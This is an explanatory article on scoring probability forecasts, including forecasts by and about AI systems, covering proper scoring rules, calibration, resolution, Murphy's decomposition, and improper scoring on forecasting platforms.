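# Scoring AI forecasts for the information they carry: proper scoring rules, their limits, and forecasters who influence the outcome

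## What it means to score a forecast, and why closeness is not information

A probability forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome of a question. For example, it might give a 30% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by December and a 70% chance that none will. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the actual outcome into a number. Averaging these numbers over many questions lets us compare forecasters by their records. Scores here are losses, so lower is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

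The practice comes from meteorology. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a way to grade rain forecasts so that forecasters would gain nothing by "hedging" or "playing the system". *Rational Decisions* (1952), by the statistician I. J. Good, proposed the main alternative, a logarithmic score.

The phrase "AI forecast" can mean a person's forecast about AI, such as when a system will match a professional programmer, or an AI system's forecast about the world, such as one about inflation, a border conflict or a swimming record. Both kinds are now common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, puts several AI systems about level with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records (though the human forecasts in that comparison date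 from 2024). The same institute also surveys experts about the future of AI. The same scoring rules apply to both kinds of forecast, because a scoring rule uses only a probability and an outcome.

### Point forecasts, probabilities and questions that resolve

"Human-level AI in 2030" is a point forecast, a single best guess. Someone could make it while nearly certain of 2030, or while thinking 2030 only slightly more likely than 2029 or 2035. So if 2030 passes without human-level AI, we can tell that the guess was wrong, but not how wrong.

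A probability forecast includes the uncertainty that a single predicted date leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others expected of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat those medians as one person's view (a simplification, since a different expert may be the median for each answer) and multiply these conditional chances by 80%, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance of no AGI this century is 20%. These figures don't support a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050, because they put the chance below even.

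Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that its outcome is settled. To resolve, a question needs a deadline, wording precise enough that people with otherwise different views would agree on the answer, and a source or judge to consult. "Human-level AI" is not precise enough. The institute's survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. People could still argue about whether a given system qualified, so the survey asked whether more than half of its own panelists would agree that such a system exists. This makes the question resolvable, but it also makes it partly a question about the panelists.

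Other questions are much easier to settle. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, generates half of its questions from public data. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record on October 28, 2025, according to Wikipedia. Some questions in the benchmark require more judgment. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, cites one on whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025, which requires someone to decide what counts as "widely."

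Even a cleanly resolved question is weak evidence about a forecaster, since a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance that a lab will release its next model by June, and June passes with no release. The forecast may still have been right, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. If the lab does release the model, that outcome favors the analyst over a rival who said 50%, but only by seven to five.

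Evidence builds up over many questions, but more slowly than most people would guess. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question, when each event has a 50% chance of happening. Over 100 questions, this forecaster still has about a 16% chance of outscoring a rival who knows the true odds, and the chance falls to about 2% over 400 questions. MacKay, a mathematician, won a departmental contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, but the winning margin was a tenth of what would have made luck an unlikely explanation, and MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck. ForecastBench can get around this problem by posing 500 questions every two weeks, but the AGI question will resolve only once, possibly decades from now.

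### Describing a record

In a made-up example, two people forecast the same 100 questions, each asking whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a certain test by a certain date. Twenty of the questions resolve yes, so the base rate, which is the share that resolve yes, is 20%. The first forecaster, a repeater, knows the base rate from similar past questions and answers 20% every time. The second, an expert with strong opinions, gives 95% to 30 of the questions and 1% to the other 70. Of the 30 questions the expert put at 95%, 15 resolve yes, and of the 70 at 1%, 5 do.

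Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The repeater is perfectly calibrated, because AI systems passed 20% of the tests the repeater marked 20%. The expert is not well calibrated, because AI systems passed only half of the tests the expert marked 95%.

Sharpness is how narrow or extreme forecasts are, regardless of the outcome. An expert who forecasts 95% and 1% for AI tests is sharp even before the results are known, unlike someone who forecasts 20% for all of them. Sharpness is worth having only if the forecasts are also calibrated. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated.

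Resolution (unrelated to a question's resolving) is how much the frequency of the event differs between a forecaster's different forecasts. AI systems passed 50% of the tests in the expert's first pile and about 7% of those in the second, so the expert could partly distinguish tests the systems would pass from tests they would fail. The repeater has only one pile and therefore no resolution. Resolution is the part of a forecaster's record that reflects information about the outcomes, and it does not depend on the stated probabilities being right. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, notes in its guide that a forecast system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong. For example, an analyst who gave a 10% chance of passing to every test that AI passed and 90% to every test it failed would have terrible calibration but perfect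 resolution, because anyone who noticed the pattern could work out every outcome from the forecasts.

Closeness is how near forecasts lie to outcomes, as measured by an average score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Someone who answers 50% to every question about AI, or about anything else, scores 0.25. The two forecasters come out like this, with a third row for a reader who keeps the expert's two piles and corrects the labels:

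| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeater | 20% on all 100 questions | 0.16 |
| Expert, as stated | 95% on 30 questions, 1% on 70 | 0.18 |
| Expert, with labels corrected | 50% on 30 questions, 7% on 70 | 0.12 |

### How a good score can be empty

By closeness the repeater beats the expert. But someone trying to work out which tests AI systems will pass learns nothing from the repeater beyond the base rate, and learns a good deal from the expert, once they have discounted the confidence. (The correction in the third row uses the results themselves. A real reader would have to take it from the expert's earlier record and hope that the habit persists.)

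Real forecasters behave like this expert. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was under 20%. The high forecasts were badly overconfident, but the set was still useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

AI systems tend to err in the other direction. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving something like 60% where 85% would be right. They applied a fixed correction that pushes every probability away from 50%, and their system's Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.114 to 0.108. The correction used no new evidence, and questions that had the same probability before it still had the same probability afterward, so the forecasts moved closer to the outcomes on average without carrying more information.

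Easy questions can also make a forecaster look better. If only 5 of 100 questions about AI resolve yes, a repeater who says 5% throughout scores just under 0.05. Superforecasters have a worse score on ForecastBench, 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, but this doesn't show that the repeater is the better forecaster, because the repeater had easier questions. Meteorologists' stock example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. MacKay holds that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

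### Information that somebody else already had

A forecaster can get a low score with high resolution by using someone else's information. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a public probability. These prices are usually good forecasts, and copying them is an easy way to look like a good forecaster. The runner-up in MacKay's World Cup contest, a pure mathematician, submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds.

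Language models have done the same. ForecastBench's market questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants to the main leaderboard receive the current market forecast with each question. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led the AI entries on these questions. Bastani and colleagues compared its answers with the forecasts in its prompts. The correlation was 0.994, and half of the answers were within half a percentage point of the market. They judged that the tactic works but "reveals little about underlying capabilities".

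*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the same leaderboard, calculated the score on market questions of an imaginary entrant who returns the price in the prompt unchanged. As of August 2026, this copier would have equaled or beaten 204 of the 273 entries. Many of those 204 must have had some resolution without improving on the price, since a system that starts from a market price and makes it slightly worse will still separate likely events from unlikely ones.

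A forecast's contribution is how much it improves prediction for someone who already has a public reference forecast, such as a market price. An AI system that copies the price has a contribution of zero, however close its forecasts are to the outcomes. The repeater also contributes nothing to anyone who can look up the base rate. Unlike the repeater's forecasts, the copier's do carry information about individual questions, but all of it comes from the market.

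A forecaster's contribution can also be positive when its closeness is poor. Alur and colleagues withheld market prices from their AI system and tested it on 1,610 questions drawn from 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), so a trader judging by closeness alone would ignore the system and use the price. But a blend of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either. The system had picked up something that the traders had missed or underweighted. In a different experiment, they found the opposite. The best language-model forecaster in earlier work on ForecastBench was given market prices in its prompt and scored 0.109 on a set of market questions where the price alone scored 0.096, so it would have done better by repeating the price.

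Contribution is usually the quantity that matters to someone deciding whom to listen to about AI. It is also the hardest of these quantities to get from a published leaderboard, because it depends on what information the listener already has. A forecast of next year's benchmark results might be very useful to a reader with no other source and useless to one who follows a market on the same question. Long-range questions about AI often have no market worth copying and no long run of similar past events from which to take a base rate, so it is unclear what the reference forecast should be.

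Another difficulty is that people who forecast AI often also build it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the beliefs of five groups, including employees at AI companies, whose work may affect how the questions resolve.

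## How proper scoring rules work

The comparisons so far rely on forecasters having stated the probabilities they believed. That is safe only if they had nothing to gain by stating different ones, which depends on the scoring formula.

### The formal definition

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by December. Let p be the probability of yes that a forecaster reports, and q the probability that the forecaster believes. A scoring rule S assigns a loss of S(p, 1) if the answer turns out to be yes and S(p, 0) if it turns out to be no. Before anyone knows the outcome, the forecaster expects a loss of

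S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

In this notation, the rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the same definition for outcomes of any kind, with probability distributions in place of p and q.

A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a forecast gets a loss of 1 if it is on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.3 from reporting 70%, and also from reporting 51% or 99%. Reporting honestly minimizes this forecaster's expected loss, but so does any other report above 50%.

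Multiplying a rule by a positive constant doesn't change what a forecaster should report, and neither does adding an amount the forecaster can't affect. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open does both. It adds up the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which makes its Brier scores twice the ones used here, and it subtracts the crowd's score from each forecaster's. Multiplying by a number that depends on the outcome, however, can change what a forecaster should report, and people who design scores have done this by accident more than once.

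### Two proofs

For the Brier score, the loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain p, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting something different. The term (p − q)² is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

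For the log score, the loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Subtracting the expected loss of an honest report from the expected loss of reporting p leaves an excess of

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the believed probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of believed to reported probability. It is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality to p/q and to (1 − p)/(1 − q) gives −D ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, with equality only if p = q. So the log score is strictly proper too.

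The table shows the expected losses of a forecaster who believes 70%, with a third rule, absolute error, for comparison.

| Report | Brier score | Log score (nats) | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 50% adds the same expected loss for this forecaster as reporting 90%. Under the log score, reporting 90% adds nearly twice as much expected loss as reporting 50%, and reporting 100% risks an infinite loss. Because of differences like these, two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and avoids infinities by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against casually making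 extreme forecasts, because moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

### How an improper rule fails

Absolute error, the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, looks like a reasonable way to measure closeness. But a forecaster who believes 70% expects a loss of

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

which keeps falling as p rises, so the best report is 100%. For a general belief q, the expected loss is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the best report is always at one end: 0% for any belief below one half and 100% for any belief above it. An expert paid by this rule would call every question about AI a certainty, and a reader couldn't tell a belief of 55% from one of 95%.

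Even specialists can mistake an improper rule for a proper one. ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote that the index was strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. Readers objected, and the three withdrew the claim in March 2026. On a single question, the square root of the squared error is just the absolute error, so the best report is 0% or 100%. The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best report is very close to 70%, and ForecastBench tests each system on hundreds. The index also didn't change the leaderboard's order, because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging.

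Meteorologists' skill scores have a similar defect. A skill score measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the base rate, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For example, suppose there is only one question, the base rate is 20%, and the forecaster also believes 20%. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's, which is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Errors therefore count sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 1.5%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that here too the advantage of hedging fades as the number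 of independent forecasts grows.

### The curve behind every proper rule

In both proofs, the expected loss split into a part that depends only on the belief and an excess that vanishes when the report is honest. Every proper rule works this way:

expected loss = H(q) + d(p, q)

Waghmare and Ziegel call H the entropy of the rule and d its divergence. For the Brier score, H is q(1 − q) and d is (p − q)². For the log score, H is the Shannon entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

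The reason is easiest to see on a graph with the belief q along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and expected loss up the side. Under the Brier score, a report of 90% has an expected loss of 0.81 for someone certain of no and 0.01 for someone certain of yes. For beliefs in between, the expected loss lies on the straight line joining those two points. Every other report has its own line. The curve H, which shows the expected loss from honest reporting at each belief, is a dome that rises from 0 at each end to 0.25 in the middle. The 90% line is tangent to the dome at q = 0.9, where 90% is the honest report, and lies above it everywhere else. At q = 0.7, the line is 0.04 above the dome, which is the extra loss that someone who believes 70% expects from reporting 90% instead.

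The argument works in both directions. If a rule is proper, then the honest loss at each belief is the lowest of all the lines at that point, and the lower edge of a family of straight lines can never bend upward. So H is concave, the mathematical term for dome-shaped. Conversely, we can start with any smooth concave curve H, draw its tangent at p and use the heights of the tangent at the two ends as the losses:

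S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) and S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p)

where H′ is the slope. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so no report can beat the honest one. If the curve has a straight stretch, all the reports along that stretch share one tangent, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The rule that counts wrong calls is an example: its curve is a tent with two straight sides.

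The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this result in 1956 for questions with finitely many outcomes, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery published a proof of a general version that also covers quantities such as dates and temperatures. They treat scores as rewards rather than penalties, so their theorem matches each proper rule with a convex (bowl-shaped) function instead of a concave one. The theorem holds for "regular" rules, which roughly means that an honest forecaster's expected score is always finite.

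The dome also shows what a forecaster gains by learning more. An analyst at 50% on some question about AI expects a Brier score of 0.25. If a week of research would move the analyst to either 80% or 20%, the expected score would fall to 0.16, an improvement of 0.09. Under the log score, the improvement would be 0.19 nats. Those units aren't comparable, but the shape of the dome affects how hard a forecaster should work. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who must predict a biased coin and can pay a fixed amount for each practice flip. Under any proper rule, the expert does best by honestly reporting what the flips showed, but some rules give the expert more reason than others to keep flipping.

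### Dates and benchmark scores

Many forecasts about AI concern a quantity, such as the year in which a system first passes some test or the score that next year's best model will get. If we divide the range into bins and apply the log score, only the probability given to the bin that came true counts. Two forecasts that give that bin the same probability get the same score, even if one puts the rest of its probability close to the outcome and the other puts it far away.

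The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for near misses. It turns the question into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold x: "Will the outcome be x or lower?" The forecast implies a probability F(x) for each of these, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below the threshold x and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as the most popular rule among meteorologists for such quantities. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

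Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will first pass a test in 2027, 50% in 2028 and 30% in 2029. The chance of a pass is then 20% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. If AI first passes in 2029, both threshold questions resolve no, and the CRPS is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. If it first passes in 2028, the CRPS is 0.2² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.13. The score is in years here, and would be in points for a forecast of a benchmark score. Given their own beliefs, the forecaster expects a score of 0.37. Someone with the same beliefs who put 100% on 2028 would expect 0.50.

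When a forecast puts all its probability on one value, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the distance between that value and the outcome. This puts point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale. The CRPS can also be computed from samples, as their average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between two independent samples. This is convenient for an AI system that produces many simulated futures but no explicit formula for their distribution.

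Some questions about AI also need to allow for the answer "never." The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 20% chance to no AGI this century, and a distribution with some probability on "never" has no finite mean. One solution is to add up the Brier scores only for thresholds up to 2100. The total is still a sum of Brier scores, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus also sets bounds on its date and number questions, and it scores an outcome beyond a bound as if the question were a yes-or-no question about crossing that bound.

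### What a single best guess reveals

If someone asks for one date instead of a distribution, the best answer depends on how they will score it. Suppose a researcher gives an AI milestone a 40% chance of coming in 2028, a 30% chance in 2030 and a 30% chance in 2060. The median of this distribution is 2030 and the mean is about 2038.

Under squared error, the best report is the mean. The expected squared error of a guess g is (g − mean)² plus the variance, and the guess affects only the first part. Under absolute error, the best report is the median. Moving the guess slightly later takes it further from every outcome before it and closer to every outcome after it, so moving it reduces the expected error until half the probability lies on each side. The same researcher, with the same beliefs, should therefore report 2038 under squared error and 2030 under absolute error. A survey that asks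 for a "best guess" without specifying the mean or the median may get a mixture of the two.

This also explains why absolute error fails for yes-or-no questions. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, the mean of the outcome is the probability of yes, which is why squared error works. The median is 1 or 0, whichever is more likely, so absolute error rewards forecasting 1 or 0 instead of the probability.

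Neither loss recovers the uncertainty that a single date leaves out. A second researcher who was almost certain of 2030 would also give 2030 as the median, so any formula that scores only that number must give both researchers the same score, whatever happens. A long record of point forecasts would eventually show how large each researcher's errors usually were. But readers still couldn't tell which forecasts to rely on, because the researchers never said which ones they were sure of.

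### Contests that reward exaggeration

The proofs assume that a forecaster wants the best expected score. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that paying forecasters according to a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting their best strategy, but such payments are rare outside experimental labs. Most real-world forecasting takes place in competitions that rank forecasters.

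Suppose several people forecast the same event and the best score wins a prize. Under any strictly proper rule, including the Brier and log scores, the highest forecast wins if the event happens and the lowest wins if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, and whose rivals' forecasts range from 40% to 90%, cannot win by reporting 70%, but by their own estimate has a 70% chance of winning if they report 95%.

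The incentive to distort answers weakens as a tournament adds questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind every question faced 30 rivals over five questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the answers. Beyond about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. A separate simulation had ten yes-or-no questions and several types of player. The most successful were skilled forecasters who changed their answer to the question closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of the same skill reached the top five less often than any other type, including the unskilled.

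A forecaster can also improve an average score by choosing which questions to answer. An honest answer to a question with true probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), so someone whose average is 0.09 would expect to improve it by skipping every question where q is between 10% and 90%, even if they know q exactly. Propriety concerns only which probability to report once the forecaster has decided to answer a question.

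Forecasters also face incentives from outside the scoring formula. In a contest, explaining a forecast helps rivals, and Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who commented less for that reason. The organizers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, eventually required at least three comments from each participant. Delays in scoring also affect incentives. On a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against a large technology company, one leading forecaster remarked that a yes would bring points soon, while a no would come only years later, when the forecaster would probably no longer care. This problem must be worse for AGI questions that may stay open for decades.

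### A question that closes early

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site founded at Georgetown University, was improper. Both sites ran on software from the company Cultivate Labs. The software computed a Brier score for each day a forecast stood, averaged the daily scores, and multiplied the average by the share of the question's open days on which the forecaster had a forecast. The flaw appears when a question closes early because the event has happened.

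In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves no after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. If the event happens, those two weeks are the forecaster's whole record, and the loss is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the record. The expected loss is

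0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · p²

which is lowest at p ≈ 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should say 74%, and by doing so cuts the expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026. The gap between belief and best report can be even wider. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives a best report of about 88%. (The paper's own figure is 99.86%, but that comes from entering 1% as 1 in the formula.)

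As with the skill score, the outcome determines how much each error counts. Many questions about AI have the structure that causes this problem. For example, "Will the lab release its next model before the end of next year?" can resolve yes on any day but no only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen found that the crowd's forecast on Good Judgment Open that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date started out too high, which is consistent with the incentive. They doubted that anyone had done this deliberately. People may have learned from their scores that starting high worked.

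The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance by dividing by the number of days the question was scheduled to last. Each day then works like a separate question with a proper score. The drawback is that forecasters who were right about an event get a surprisingly small score if it happens early. This complaint is common enough that Metaculus, which already scored questions this way, has an FAQ entry about it.

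Good Judgment Inc, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, where its superforecasters first became known, but other participants voted against a correction. It said superforecasters now work on a separate platform that uses a proper scoring rule. But the company recruits new superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on Good Judgment Open, so the flawed rule may have somewhat influenced who became one.

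### What the platforms have changed

Metaculus has changed the most. In 2021 it was criticized for giving cash prizes to only the top few places. Since March 2024, it has divided each tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score relative to the other participants, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The method needs many questions because squaring still favors gamblers. A guaranteed total of 10 earns a share proportional to 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns one proportional to 200 on average. Over many questions, luck affects the totals less, so forecasters gain less from gambling.

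A Cultivate Labs developer, posting as BenRoesch on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that prizes for top places were a regular worry. The company had previously tried one of the solutions that Sempere and Lawsen recommend, a lottery in which better scores give better odds of a prize, and found it "somewhat helpful". CSET-Foretell passed to the University of Maryland and then to the research organization RAND, which has since closed the program. RAND's archived leaderboards rank 3,433 forecasters by Brier score relative to the crowd.

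Good Judgment Open appears not to have changed its rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023 and still posted in December 2025, describes the same multiplication by participation rate. Questions about whether something will happen "by" a date still generally close as soon as it happens, and the FAQ mentions no correction for early closing. If there is none, a forecaster who thinks a lab has a 10% chance of releasing a model by June can still expect a better score by starting with a forecast above 10%.

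## Splitting a score into calibration and information

A proper rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but it still reduces a whole record to one number. A poor Brier score may come from someone who knows little, or from someone who knows a lot and overstates it. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who studied hedging under skill scores, found an identity that tells the two apart:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

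Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Meteorologists usually call this term "reliability", although a high value is bad. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so a forecaster can lower the score only by reducing miscalibration or increasing resolution.

### Deriving the identity

We group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave them. For group k, let p_k be that probability, o_k the share of the group's questions that resolved yes, and w_k the group's share of all questions. Let b be the base rate.

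Within a group, the forecaster loses (1 − p_k)² on a share o_k of the questions and p_k² on the rest. The average loss is

o_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − o_k)p_k² = (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

This is the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k)

The sum of the (p_k − o_k)² terms is the miscalibration. What remains is the score the forecaster would have had by stating each group's actual frequency. To split that remainder, note that the average of some squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. The frequencies o_k average to b, so

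Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k) = b − Σ w_k o_k² = b(1 − b) − Σ w_k(o_k − b)²

Here b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which is also the score of someone who states the base rate every time. The sum Σ w_k(o_k − b)² is the resolution.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* reaches the same result by comparing scores. It recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each probability with the event's frequency in its group. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate.

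### Three forecasters

Suppose A, B and C answer the same 100 questions about AI, of which 40 resolve yes. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A forecasts 40% on every question. B forecasts 70% on 40 questions, 34 of which resolve yes, and 30% on the other 60, 6 of which resolve yes. C forecasts 100% on 50 questions, 30 of which resolve yes, and 0% on the other 50, 10 of which resolve yes.

B's two groups have frequencies of 85% and 10%, so

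miscalibration = 0.4(0.70 − 0.85)² + 0.6(0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.033

resolution = 0.4(0.85 − 0.40)² + 0.6(0.10 − 0.40)² = 0.135

and B's Brier score is 0.033 − 0.135 + 0.24 = 0.138. The same steps for A and C give the rest of the table.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score if recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
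| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

C scores worse than A, but C's forecasts carry more information, as with the overconfident expert and the repeater earlier. Events C called certain happened three times as often as events C called impossible. Reading C's 100% as 60% and 0% as 20% would lower C's score to 0.20, while no relabeling could improve A's.

Someone who must act on the probabilities as stated is still better off with A. But correcting C's forecasts requires only C's past record, while adding resolution to A's would require new evidence about the questions.

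### The log score and mutual information

Murphy's identity isn't special to the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved a version for every strictly proper rule, using the rule's own divergence d and entropy H:

average score = Σ w_k d(p_k, o_k) − Σ w_k d(b, o_k) + H(b)

The terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the log score, resolution is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' frequencies and the base rate. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the forecast and the outcome, and define it as

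I = Σ P(f, y) ln [P(f, y) / (P(f)P(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of a forecast f and an outcome y. P(f, y) is how often the two occur together, and P(f)P(y) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. Mutual information is zero if the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. It reaches its maximum, the entropy of the outcome, when knowing the forecast is enough to know the outcome.

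For example, on 34 of the 100 questions, B said 70% and the answer was yes. If B's forecasts had been unrelated to the outcomes, we would expect 16 such questions. Adding up the terms for all four combinations of forecast and outcome gives B a mutual information of 0.31 nats, out of an uncertainty of 0.67. C has 0.09 nats and A has none.

C's log score is infinite because ten events that C called impossible happened. Only the miscalibration term is infinite. Mutual information stays finite because it depends on how C grouped the questions, not on the probabilities C assigned to each group.

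### Why more information cannot hurt on average

If resolution measures information, someone who knows more should get a better score. They do under every proper rule, provided they use the information correctly. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) call this information monotonicity in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, and use it to design payments for crowd workers, such as students grading one another's essays, when nobody can check the answers.

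Suppose an analyst has seen evidence X about whether an AI system will pass a test, and a colleague has seen both X and further evidence Z. If each reports the correct probability given what they have seen, the colleague's expected loss is no higher than the analyst's.

For any given values of X and Z, the chance of a pass is P(yes | X, Z), which is what the colleague reports. Under a proper rule, no report has a lower expected loss at that probability, and that includes the analyst's, P(yes | X). So the colleague does at least as well as the analyst for every possible X and Z, and therefore on average.

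Under a strictly proper rule, the two forecasters tie only if they always give the same forecast. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, give the equivalent condition that learning Z tells someone who already knows X nothing more about the outcome. They also prove a similar result for point forecasts, but extra information can go unrewarded in that case. For example, a researcher who learns that an AI milestone is either closer or much further away than it seemed may end up with the same median date as before. What the researcher learned then doesn't improve their score under absolute error, which scores only the median.

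The result holds only if forecasters use their information correctly. C has all of A's information and more, but scores worse because C misuses it. The result is also about expected scores, so luck can reverse the order over any particular set of questions. And it applies only when one person knows everything the other knows. Two researchers at different AI labs will usually each know something the other doesn't.

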